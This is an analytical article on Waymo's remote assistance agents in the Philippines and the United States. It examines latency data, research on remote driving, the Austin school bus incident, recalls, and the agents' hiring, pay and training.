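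Cost is an obvious possible reason for using agents in the Philippines, though Waymo has not given it. According to Fortune, Filipino call-centre workers earn from 15,000 pesos (about $243) to more than 120,000 pesos a month. Waymo has not published its agents' pay, which may be higher than that of call-centre workers. CleanTechnica's Philippine sources attributed the choice to skills, data protection law and good network connections rather than to cheap labour.

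### Philippine views of the work

Philippine coverage has been calmer than American coverage, and sometimes proud. CleanTechnica's article describes agents with backgrounds in mapping, vehicle tracking and driver-assistance systems, and calls the country "an operational control layer for the driverless era". Technobaboy's *US robotaxi company admits to using remote operators from the Philippines* (2026) reported American worries about outsourced jobs, security and training. Asian Journal, a Filipino-American newspaper, gave a neutral account of the hearing. Neither CleanTechnica nor Asian Journal quoted any of the agents, so the debate over their competence largely lacks their own views.

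Waymo's agents are part of a wider trade in which people help machines remotely. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* describes young Filipinos who use headsets and joysticks to help shelf-stacking robots in Tokyo's convenience stores when they falter, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. The workers' employer says that people willing to stack shelves are hard to find in Japan, so the work helps fill a labour shortage. In the United States, by contrast, taxi drivers are competing with the cars that the Philippine agents support.

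The work may not last. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported that automation was starting to replace tasks in both countries, although Philippine unemployment had fallen to about 5 per cent by July. McNamara expects Waymo's cars to need less help per mile. Motional told Markey that it can use its agents' answers as training data to reduce the need for agents. If Waymo does the same, its Philippine workers are helping to automate their own jobs and could face the job losses that the American drivers fear.

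### The questions of fact

Better data would not settle the argument about jobs, which turns largely on whose employment American policy should protect. Most of the safety argument depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- Does advice from the Philippines arrive late enough to matter to a car that is still driving itself?
- How often does a car act on a wrong answer?
- Do agents with Philippine licences make more mistakes on American streets than their American colleagues, given the same training?
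- Do the overseas centres expose the cars or their passengers' data to attacks or legal demands that American centres would avoid?
- How much do the cars depend on human answers in the first place?

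## Does distance make the help slower and less safe?

By Waymo's own figures, distance slows the help by about a fifth of a second per exchange. How much this matters depends on how long the rest of the exchange takes. Distance directly lengthens the transmission in both directions, but not any wait for a free agent or the time the agent needs to decide.

Markey's question about delays also covered the wait before a person starts to deal with a request, but McNamara broke down only the transmission times. He defined latency as the time needed to send information between agent and car, which leaves out the time to assign, review and answer the request. By that definition, the median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad.

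For the whole exchange he gave only an average of "a matter of seconds", with no separate figure for the Philippines, which makes it hard for either side to prove its case. The wait for an agent depends on how many are on duty, and hiring abroad may let Waymo have more of them working. If the extra staff shorten the average wait by at least a fifth of a second, they make up for the delay that distance adds.

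### How Waymo compares with the other companies

Markey's office collected transmission times from five of the seven companies.

| Company and location of agents | One-way transmission time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, United States | 150 ms | Median |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Median |
| May Mobility, Michigan | 100–140 ms | Usual range |
| May Mobility, Michigan | 500 ms | Worst case |
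| Nuro, United States | 200 ms | Typical; Markey's office treats it as an average |
| Motional, Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Typical; Markey's office treats them as averages |
| Zoox, United States | 333 ms | Worst case |
| Aurora and Tesla, United States | None given | |

Motional's agents all work in Las Vegas, yet information from the car takes 300 ms to reach them, which is longer than Waymo's median for the Philippines. Keeping agents in the country evidently doesn't guarantee that they get information sooner. Motional's round trip, at 380 ms, does seem shorter than Waymo's to the Philippines. If messages take equally long in both directions, Waymo's round trip would be about 500 ms for the Philippines and 300 ms for the American centres.

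The companies' figures may not be directly comparable. Video contains much more data than a short reply, and Motional's two figures differ by a factor of almost four. McNamara did not say which direction his medians describe, so the picture that a Philippine agent sees could be more than 250 ms old. The companies may also have started and stopped timing at different points, for instance before or after the car compresses its video. A few very slow messages raise an average but hardly change a median, so comparing Waymo's medians with other companies' averages probably makes Waymo's delays look slightly shorter by comparison.

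### Cable length and the 100 ms gap

McNamara told Markey that "physical distance is significantly less important than network distance". Network distance roughly means the route a message takes and the equipment it passes through. As evidence, he pointed out that Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency to the cars. Markey's office replied that Waymo's slower overseas link undermines the claim.

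The American comparison is a weak test of the effect of distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so 1,000 miles of cable adds only 8 ms, which could easily be lost when Waymo rounds its medians to "approximately" 150 ms. The Pacific crossing is a better test. The Philippines are some 11,000 km from California, so a signal needs at least 55 ms to get there, even through a perfectly straight cable. Distance therefore accounts for more than half of the 100 ms gap between Waymo's American and overseas centres. Better routing might recover some of the other 45 ms, but it cannot reduce the 55 ms.

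McNamara's claim about the total delay is better supported. A message to an American centre already takes 150 ms, and hardly any of that can be due to distance. Much of it probably comes from processing video and sending it over a mobile network. Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2024) report average video delays of 205 ms in tests on 3G networks and 183 ms on 4G in *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They also found reports of remote operation delays on 5G ranging from 60 to 260 ms.

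That 200 ms spread on 5G is twice the difference in delay between Waymo's American and overseas centres. A car with a poor signal could wait longer for a message from Arizona than a car with a good signal waits for one from the Philippines. But the Pacific crossing adds to the delay from the mobile connection, so at any given moment a car will nearly always have a slower link to the Philippines than to Arizona.

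### What a fifth of a second adds

A car at 30 mph travels 2.0 metres in the 150 ms its video takes to reach an American agent, and 3.4 metres in the 250 ms it takes to reach an agent in the Philippines. The agent in the Philippines therefore sees the car about 1.3 metres further behind its true position. Over the round trip, the overseas link adds about 200 ms, in which the car travels 2.7 metres.

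Waymo says the connection to its agents is as fast as a blink, which McNamara put at between 100 and 400 ms. That is true for a message in one direction, but a round trip to the Philippines takes about 500 ms, longer than the slowest blink in his range.

The extra 200 ms is still a small part of the time a car spends waiting for an answer. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, it is 4 per cent of the wait. Koopman speaks of "a few tens of seconds", though he gives no measurements, and at 20 seconds it is 1 per cent. A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in five seconds, so a question too urgent for an agent in the Philippines would nearly always be too urgent for one in Arizona too.

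For safety, the important interval runs from the last thing the agent noticed to the moment the advice arrives. This is shorter than the whole exchange because Waymo's agents watch live video while they think, so they can take account of changes until just before they answer. If an agent needs one second to notice something and enter an answer, the interval is about 1.3 seconds from an American centre and 1.5 seconds, or 15 per cent longer, from the Philippines. That increase matters more than the 4 per cent increase in the whole exchange, but the agent's reaction time still makes up most of the interval.

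Waiting for a free agent can easily add more delay than the distance to the Philippines does. During the San Francisco power cut, a backlog of requests delayed some responses, according to Waymo's explanation in The Verge. Zoox told Markey that it monitors its agents' workload in real time and will offer fewer robotaxis if necessary. There is no public information on how long Waymo's cars wait for an agent on a normal evening.

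### The 300 ms warning

Markey's letter and his office's report both cite research that found problems at a latency of 300 ms. In *Teleoperation*, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) had 28 people remotely drive a simulated car through several scenarios with different delays. They measured how well the participants drove and asked how demanding they found it. A delay of about 300 ms was enough to make the driving worse, and participants lost confidence in remote driving as the study went on.

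Markey's letter fairly summarised the 28-person simulator study as finding that 300 ms of latency can reduce driving performance. In a later report, his office wrote that the same latency could make remote driving "dangerous", which a simulator study of that size cannot establish. In the same paragraph, his office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

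Remote driving is so sensitive to delay because the driver is constantly correcting the car's course. A driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel and watches for the result. If the result appears late, the driver tends to turn too far and then has to steer back. Kamtam and colleagues describe remote drivers who oversteer, understeer and press the pedals unevenly because of latency. When an assistant tells a car which lane the cones have closed, the car still steers itself using its own sensors, so steering corrections don't have to cross the Pacific.

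If Waymo's agents did steer the cars, the 300 ms warning would apply to agents in Arizona too. A remote driver has to wait for the command to reach the car and for the picture to come back, which would take about 300 ms from Waymo's American centres. McNamara said Waymo does not use remote driving at all because of its sensitivity to latency.

More recent work on remote driving mostly supports the warning. According to thresholds cited by Kamtam and colleagues, a constant delay below 170 ms has little effect, and operators can adapt to anything below 300 ms. Between 300 and 500 ms, driving becomes difficult even at low speed, and above 700 ms it is nearly impossible to respond in time. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people steering a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Both speed and accuracy first fell significantly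 between 200 and 300 ms. The statistics imply only about ten participants, and steering a small robot differs from driving a car, but the result is close to that of Neumeier and colleagues.

The vehicle can cause more delay than the network. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a test with a real vehicle, the response to a steering command took up to 750 ms, largely because of the vehicle's control system and steering. A shorter connection would not have reduced the delay much. The researchers considered remote driving safe only below 20 km/h.

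*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) studied software that keeps a vehicle in its lane using delayed camera images, and whose performance declines nonlinearly as the delay increases. An extra 100 ms may therefore be harmless on a fast link but serious on a slow one, so it is risky to judge Waymo's 100 ms gap without knowing the total delay. Nobody has published a similar curve for remote assistance.

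### Research on giving advice

Studies of remote assistance have paid more attention to the agent's interface than to network delay. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents a touchscreen interface on which a remote operator chooses high-level commands and leaves the detailed manoeuvres to the car. Fourteen experts in remote vehicle operation tried a prototype of 175 screens, covering three simulated problems. A trial of prototype screens can show whether the commands make sense to the people who would use them, but not how late a command can safely arrive.

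*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared three ways of guiding automated cars past roadworks. Participants clearly preferred planning a path to setting waypoints. They least liked guiding the car's trajectory, which they found imprecise and time-consuming. Steering tended to be less controlled with waypoints and trajectory guidance, though the researchers did not test this statistically. Some participants worried about latency and dead zones, where the signal drops out.

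The finding about time is the useful one for Waymo, because a clumsy tool can easily slow an agent by several seconds, many times the delay from sending data across the Pacific. Waymo's agents do sometimes draw paths, the method participants preferred, but no outside study has timed them doing it.

### When old information can still do harm

Most of the questions Waymo describes concern things that stay the same for half a second or more, such as cones closing a lane. Stale information is more dangerous when the answer can change between the agent's last look and the car's next move, as with a traffic light, a gap between cars or a police officer's hand signal.

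Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports such a case, described by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot. A Waymo agent told a car to turn left when the light looked yellow on the video but had already turned red on the street. Cummings, who studied the remote supervision of military drones, some of them halfway around the world from their operators, said it would help to have Waymo's assistants closer than the Philippines. Axios did not report where this agent was or how long the delay lasted, so the case shows that latency can make advice wrong, but not that distance caused this error.

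A rough calculation suggests how much distance could add to the risk of outdated advice. Suppose a yellow light lasts three seconds and an agent answers at a random moment while the video shows yellow. With a video delay of 150 ms, the chance that the real light is already red is 5 per cent. With 250 ms, it is 8 per cent. By the time the answer reaches the car, the chances have risen to 10 and 17 per cent. For this kind of question, moving the agent to the Philippines increases the risk by two thirds.

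It would be better for the car not to ask an agent this kind of question. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that the company's automated driving system does not need remote assistance for anything "safety-critical or latency-sensitive". A left turn on a changing light is both. If Cummings's account is right, at least one car took advice that Waymo had said it would not need.

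Faster links would not prevent every mistake at a traffic light. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examined cases in which a safety driver sitting in the car had to take over from a remote driver. In 7.65 per cent of them, a light had turned red as the car approached. The paper's percentages match 14 of the 183 interventions in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study of remote driving in Las Vegas. In about ten of the 14, the remote driver made the wrong decision, such as trying to cross or braking too hard. In the other four, the driver reacted late, slowly or not at all. Remote drivers have a harder job than Waymo's agents, but poor judgement still caused more of these interventions than slowness did.

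Companies can also stop advice that arrives too late from taking effect. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands. McNamara cited the car's own check of each suggestion and did not mention an expiry time.

### Rare long delays

Half of all messages take longer than the median, but the median doesn't show how much longer. Waymo's medians would still be 150 and 250 ms if one message in a thousand took five seconds. McNamara gave no worst case, saying only that latency can change and that some of it is unavoidable.

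May Mobility's worst-case latency of 500 ms is 3.6 to 5 times its usual latency. If Waymo's overseas link varied in the same proportion, its worst delays would be about 0.9 to 1.25 seconds, and a car at 30 mph would travel 12 to 17 metres in that time. This is only an illustration, because the proportion comes from a much smaller company.

Whether long delays affect overseas agents more than American ones depends on where the delays arise. If they come from the mobile network around the car, they affect both groups alike, and the overseas link stays about 100 ms slower. If they come from congestion or damage on the route across the Pacific, they affect only the overseas agents. Waymo could settle this by publishing, for each centre, the delay that 99 or 99.9 per cent of messages stay below. A single worst case would be less useful, since one rare failure can determine it.

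Researchers disagree somewhat about how much variation in delay matters. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones, and Kamtam and colleagues also consider long, variable delays the hardest to manage. But Neumeier and colleagues did not find that variable latency consistently made driving worse. An agent giving advice isn't steering, so the greater danger is probably that the picture freezes for two seconds and the agent doesn't notice.

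McNamara wrote that Waymo monitors the connection and instructs agents to escalate a request if there is "significant latency". He did not say how many milliseconds count as significant. Markey's office is right that each company appears to set its own limit.

### When the connection fails

According to McNamara, a Waymo car that loses contact with its agents can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, and it should do the same if the connection is too unstable to use. The other companies describe similar designs. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe even if no specialist answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and Nuro's come to what the company calls a safe state. Kamtam and colleagues note that British guidance also recommends that automated vehicles be able to stop safely by themselves when the connection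 fails.

A car designed to stop when it cannot reach an agent may need a person to continue its trip without needing one to avoid a crash. Markey's office treats this design as an admission that the car depends on timely advice to get through dangerous situations, but pulling over is meant to keep the car safe without that advice. The office has a stronger point when it adds that the companies are assuming the car can always reach a safe place unaided.

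That assumption sometimes fails. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews incidents involving automated vehicles, many of which seemed to require first responders at the scene to contact remote assistance or manually switch off the self-driving system. Smith, a legal scholar, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits for help. He has pushed for four years for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that a car could not meet the definition merely by stopping in a lane open to traffic.

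Pulling over can be the wrong move. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) examines the 2023 crash in which a car run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's remote staff were in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles away, and the car was already partway through pulling over when they connected, so having agents in the United States did not help. McNamara wrote that collision alerts should reach Waymo's staff in about 100 ms, though the car should pull over even without their answer. He did not explain how the car first makes sure that nobody is trapped underneath.

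If the route to the Philippines failed, the cars could still reach Arizona and Michigan. But losing both Philippine centres at once would leave about 35 agents for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 86 instead of one for every 43. Until Waymo could call in more staff, cars might well wait longer for help, even though their connections would be faster.

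## Does the car reject wrong advice?

An agent can give a wrong answer even when the connection works perfectly. The companies' main protection is the car's automated driving system (ADS), which they say will refuse unsafe advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that every company had given this assurance, but doubted it because a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

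### What the companies promised

Markey had also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. A record of past mistakes would show whether the car succeeds in rejecting wrong advice.

| Company | On unsafe advice | On past incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck would not accept a recommendation that is unsafe to follow | Named none; repeated that its staff only advise |
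| May Mobility | The ADS must approve each suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it | Confidential; pointed to federal crash data |
| Motional | The car will not proceed if it detects a risk, such as an object in its path | None |
| Nuro | The ADS overrides inputs that could create a safety risk | No list; reported no at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles |
| Tesla | Remote actions stay within a "safety envelope" | No answer |
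| Waymo | The ADS refuses unsafe paths, and can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe | Confidential |
| Zoox | The car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or is unsafe | Pointed to its public crash reports |

Markey's office overstated Tesla's answer. The envelope Steakley described consists of limits on speed and acceleration, plus checks on the connection and the car's condition. She did not explicitly write that the car would refuse a bad instruction, and an operator with a good connection to a working car could send a bad instruction that stays within those limits.

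Zoox made the broadest promise, since a car can reject advice that "conflicts with reality" only if it has already perceived that reality correctly. Waymo worded its promise more carefully. McNamara wrote that the company designed its ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions "based on real-time conditions". For other kinds of guidance, he wrote only that the ADS can refuse what it classifies as unsafe, so the outcome depends on the car's own assessment.

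### Mistakes the car can and cannot detect

The check works best on advice about where to go. The car can detect an object in the suggested path with its own sensors, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video, even if the agent was careless, tired or looking at old video.

Advice about what something means is harder for the car to check. A car may detect a large yellow vehicle with lights on it and still be unsure whether the lights are signalling traffic to stop. If the agent wrongly says they are not, the lane ahead may be empty, giving the car no obstacle to contradict the answer, even though driving on may be illegal and dangerous.

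A rough calculation shows why a well-designed car would often accept a wrong answer of this kind. Suppose the software estimates a 60 per cent chance that a bus's stop signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 99 times in 100. After an agent answers "No", that chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. Relying on the answer is therefore reasonable, but in the rare case where the agent is wrong, the car will drive past the bus.

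The car could overrule the agent only if it were nearly certain beforehand. If it began with 99.9 per cent confidence that the signals were on, the same "No" would lower that to about 91 per cent, and the car could stay where it was. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently, so the check may catch some wrong answers about meaning. But the check is weakest when the car is least certain and most needs the advice.

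A company could reduce this weakness by letting one agent tell a car to stay put but requiring two to tell it to pass a possible school bus. In the example above, a second independent "No" would cut the remaining risk from about 1 in 67 to about 1 in 6,500, though the car would wait longer. The real improvement would be smaller, because both agents would be looking at the same video and might misread it in the same way. McNamara did not say whether Waymo asks for a second opinion on any kind of question.

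### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the Austin incident on 3 March 2026 in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026, case number HWY26FH007).

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and a turn lane, with no barrier in the middle. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus showing these signals to stop and remain stopped.

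An empty Waymo Jaguar I-Pace was coming the other way in the left eastbound through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent then answered "No", and the Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind the Waymo followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, including the Waymo. There was no crash, and the NTSB reported no injuries.

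Some press accounts changed important details. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) put the car behind the bus, but the car was facing the bus from the other side of the road. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing traffic had prompted the car's question. The NTSB gave only the order of events, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

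The car had correctly stopped before it asked for help, although several human drivers had not, and it moved off only after the agent answered. This is a clear example of advice leading a safely stopped car to make an illegal manoeuvre. It is less certain that the car would have stayed stopped without the answer, because a software fault had caused other Waymo cars to move off too early after stopping for school buses.

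The case does not show that the car would have hit a child standing in front of it. When discussing the earlier software fault, Waymo argued that its sensors can still fully detect pedestrians while a car passes a bus. On East Oltorf Street, the turn lane and a westbound lane separated the car from the bus, which would have given the sensors some time to detect a child crossing. But a bus can hide a child until the last moment, and the law makes traffic wait so that nobody has to rely on a quick reaction.

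### The agent was in Michigan

The agent who answered "No" was in Novi, Michigan, according to the NTSB, so the best-documented case of wrong advice to a Waymo car involved one of the company's American centres.

Markey's office published its report four weeks after the NTSB's account. The report cited that account but did not mention Novi. Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. A reader who had just learned about the Philippine centres could easily conclude that the agent worked in one.

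A short delay is unlikely to explain the agent's wrong answer. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have led to the same correct answer. The question also required little knowledge of American traffic law, since the agent only had to say whether the signals were on. The NTSB has not explained the error. The agent may have missed the signals, misunderstood the question or had a poor view.

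Markey's third question, why the car followed the advice, is the most important. The car probably followed it because rejecting it would have required the same information the car had requested. The same would be true if the advice had come from Manila. The case is good evidence against relying on the car to reject wrong advice, but it isn't evidence that agents in the Philippines make more mistakes than those in Michigan.

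An agent in Michigan, on Waymo's faster connection, gave a wrong answer to a simple question about an American school bus. This also weakens the idea that moving the work to the United States would solve the problem. But it is a single case, so overseas agents may still do worse on average.

### The earlier software fault

Waymo's trouble with school buses began before the Austin case, and most of what is known about it concerns software. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December.

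Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall notice to NHTSA. The company programs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

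Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The form does not mention remote agents, so the fault is not evidence that they gave bad advice.

The Austin incident came eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the correction. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. But if an agent tells the car that the signals are off, the car may not apply that rule, so the correction would not necessarily have prevented the mistake on East Oltorf Street.

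### Waymo's reply and the open investigations

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January 2026, after Austin's school district documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, when pupils use the buses.

Peña replied that none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's, which somewhat supports the comparison. But his statement came before the NTSB disclosed the agent's answer, and it did not address the quality of the advice.

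McNamara's letter to Markey, sent five weeks after the incident, did not mention it either. He kept all such events confidential, partly on national security grounds. Two weeks later the NTSB published the question, the answer and the agent's location, none of which looks useful to an attacker. Companies that take part in an NTSB investigation generally may not release information from it. That rule may explain why he left out this incident, but not why he refused to discuss incidents of any kind.

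More violations followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that a Waymo car passed an Austin bus on 25 March while children were boarding. It is unclear whether an agent was involved.

On 6 November NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a new one, covering 2,895 cars, to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA also plans to determine what caused the later incidents, which could show how many followed an agent's answer.

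St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. There may also have been violations that nobody recorded or that police did not pursue.

The NTSB still described its findings as preliminary in September, and no final report seems to have appeared by early December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), was therefore premature. The agency has established that the agent answered wrongly, but it has not determined a probable cause, which could also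 include the design of the question or the car's acceptance of the answer.

### Other possible cases

The closest parallel is the case Cummings described, in which an agent told a Waymo car to turn left after the light had turned red. Her account became public through a news article, so it is weaker evidence than the NTSB's reconstruction.

A federal crash report may describe another case. Waymo told NHTSA that in January 2024 one of its cars started forward from a stop at a San Francisco junction while facing a red light. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car without touching it. The car could have misread the light itself or acted on an agent's answer, so the cause needs checking before the event is counted as bad advice. It might also be the incident that Cummings had in mind, so counting both could record the same mistake twice.

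Other incidents involve agents but not wrong advice. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB reported that an agent in Novi called the emergency services after the impact and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. It described no earlier role for the agent.

The AI Incident Database's *Remote assistance and fleet management system* links remote assistance to the San Francisco power cut and to a case in which a Waymo car stayed put while vandals smashed it with a passenger inside. The problem during the power cut was delay, and the vandalism entry does not describe any wrong advice. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting, Axios also described a failure to move the car quickly rather than wrong advice.

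*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two recalls in November 2026 that applied to all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. Both involved the kinds of scenes that lead cars to ask for help. One followed 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which cars entered closed motorway lanes, without any collisions or injuries. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers treated both as software problems. It is unclear whether any of the cars had consulted an agent first, so the recalls don't add to the count.

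### What the count leaves out

One case of wrong advice is well documented, a second rests on Cummings's account, and at least one crash report is worth checking. No known case involves an agent in the Philippines. This is weak evidence in favour of the overseas centres, because about half of Waymo's agents are in the United States. If American and overseas agents answered equally many questions and made equally many mistakes, a single documented mistake would be equally likely to come from either group.

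The count is also probably too low. The Austin case became known because the bus carried cameras and the NTSB could obtain the exchange between car and agent. To someone on the street, the Waymo looked like any other vehicle that had stopped and then driven on too soon. Motional is the only company that told Markey outright that it had no crashes or near misses involving remote advice, and its operation is much smaller than Waymo's.

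Agents could make many unseen mistakes even if they are very accurate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each answered ten requests an hour (an illustrative figure) and got 99.9 per cent right, they would give about 118 wrong answers a week. Many would be trivial, such as calling a dirty car clean, and the ADS would catch some of the others. Waymo reviews samples of its agents' work, so it should be able to estimate the real rate.

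## The workers' licences, training and employer

Without published error rates, outsiders have to judge Waymo's agents by who hires them and what tests they pass. Waymo has explained its hiring rules and training in some detail, but it has not said who employs the agents or how much they are paid.

### The unnamed vendors

McNamara told Markey that Waymo oversees its Philippine agents "through vendor partners with direct Waymo supervision". Supervisors help agents during their shifts and work with Waymo's programme managers to check the quality of the answers. He did not name the vendors or the two cities, and no reliable source seems to have identified them since.

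CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines* (2026) reported that a search of Philippine trade department records found no Waymo entity. The search proves little, because that department registers sole traders, while corporations register with the securities commission. A vendor would not be listed under Waymo's name anyway. CleanTechnica later wrote that local sources had helped it find the contractor, but it withheld the contractor's name to protect the sources.

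The best-documented candidate for the workers' employer is TaskUs, an American outsourcing company with about 60,000 employees. It advertised for a *Waymo Team Lead-3* in Chandler, Arizona, to lead a dispatch team for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. In May 2026 it also advertised "fleet response" jobs in the United States, helping cars in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. The May notice doesn't name a client, but "fleet response" is Waymo's term. The duties include guiding cars through blocked streets, narrow lanes and private driveways, much like the help shown in the clip in Waymo's explainer.

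The notices are good evidence that TaskUs works for Waymo in the United States, but only circumstantial evidence that it does so in the Philippines. TaskUs lists eleven Philippine sites, ten on Luzon and one on Bohol, in the Visayas. That fits CleanTechnica's report of one centre on Luzon and one in the Visayas, but other outsourcing firms also have offices in both.

If TaskUs does supply some of the American agents, the contrast between American employees and Filipino contractors is partly false. Other companies employ their remote staff directly. Tesla told Markey that all of its operators are in-house employees, and Aurora said its specialists are eligible for bonuses and shares.

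### Pay and hours

No Philippine agent seems to have publicly described the job. Waymo refused an interview for *When Waymo Stalls Who You Gonna Call?* and sent material it had already published. TaskUs left the salary blank in its American notice.

The nearest benchmark for the pay of Waymo's agents is ordinary call-centre work. A TaskUs listing on the Philippine government's job board, *Call Center Agent*, offered people with six months' experience 18,000 to 27,000 pesos, presumably a month (about $290 to $440 at the exchange rate Fortune used). Waymo's agents have to pass more tests, so they may well earn more. Context's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* describes low salaries and insecure jobs across the industry, but it is not about Waymo's agents.

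McNamara gave three example shifts: 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Each lasts nine hours and overlaps the next by one. He did not say how much of that time is for breaks, or how many days in a row an agent may work. Tired agents can log out to stop receiving requests, but this protects against fatigue only if they feel free to do it. Waymo scores agents on how quickly they handle requests, and it is not known whether logging out reduces an agent's pay or harms their standing with the vendor.

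Agents in the Philippines can cover the American night during their own daytime. Covering the American daytime means working through the night, because 11 a.m. in Phoenix is 2 a.m. in Manila. Many Philippine call-centre workers already work at night for American clients.

### What Waymo requires

Philippine agents must hold a valid Philippine driving licence, which Waymo says it continuously verifies. People magazine reported that the licence must cover passenger cars or vans. Applicants also go through a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. The last two are relevant because agents may have to read traffic lights on a screen or draw a path through a narrow gap.

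Waymo reviews each applicant's driving history and wants at least five years with a clean record. If it does not also require five years of regular driving, someone who rarely drives could meet this standard more easily, because they have fewer chances to break the rules. In its American notice, TaskUs asks for three years of driving experience.

Drug testing continues after hiring. Every three months, 45 per cent of agents take a random drug and alcohol test, an average of 1.8 tests per agent per year. If Waymo draws the names afresh each time, about 9 per cent of agents would go a year without a test. US federal rules for commercial lorry drivers have in recent years required the number of random drug tests each year to equal half the number of drivers.

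Training combines lectures on how the automated driving system works, observation of experienced agents, simulations that replay real events, and supervised work on live requests. It also covers local American road rules. Agents must pass a separate certification test for each type of request before handling it alone, and must recertify every six months. Team leaders review samples of each agent's work and hold monthly coaching sessions. McNamara did not give the training's length, pass marks or failure rates.

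The Event Response Team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police, and operates the tool that moves a stranded car at 2 mph. Philippine agents therefore do not need the certificates or spoken English that those tasks require, though they may still have to interpret a difficult street scene.

### Carter's doubts about English and road signs

Carter warned that overseas agents "may not understand English, our road signs, and American traffic laws". He wrote this the day before McNamara set out Waymo's requirements, so he could not have considered them.

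His doubt about English is weak, because Waymo requires at least level B2, the fourth of six levels on the Common European Framework of Reference. Someone at B2 can follow the main ideas of a complex text, including technical discussion in their own field, and can talk with native speakers without much strain on either side. English is also an official language of the Philippines and the usual language of its road signs.

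The work may require less English than that, since the cars' questions are often multiple choice, according to a Waymo statement in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. But B2 is still some way short of native fluency, and someone at that level might not understand a handwritten detour sign full of abbreviations. Waymo has not said how it tests applicants' English.

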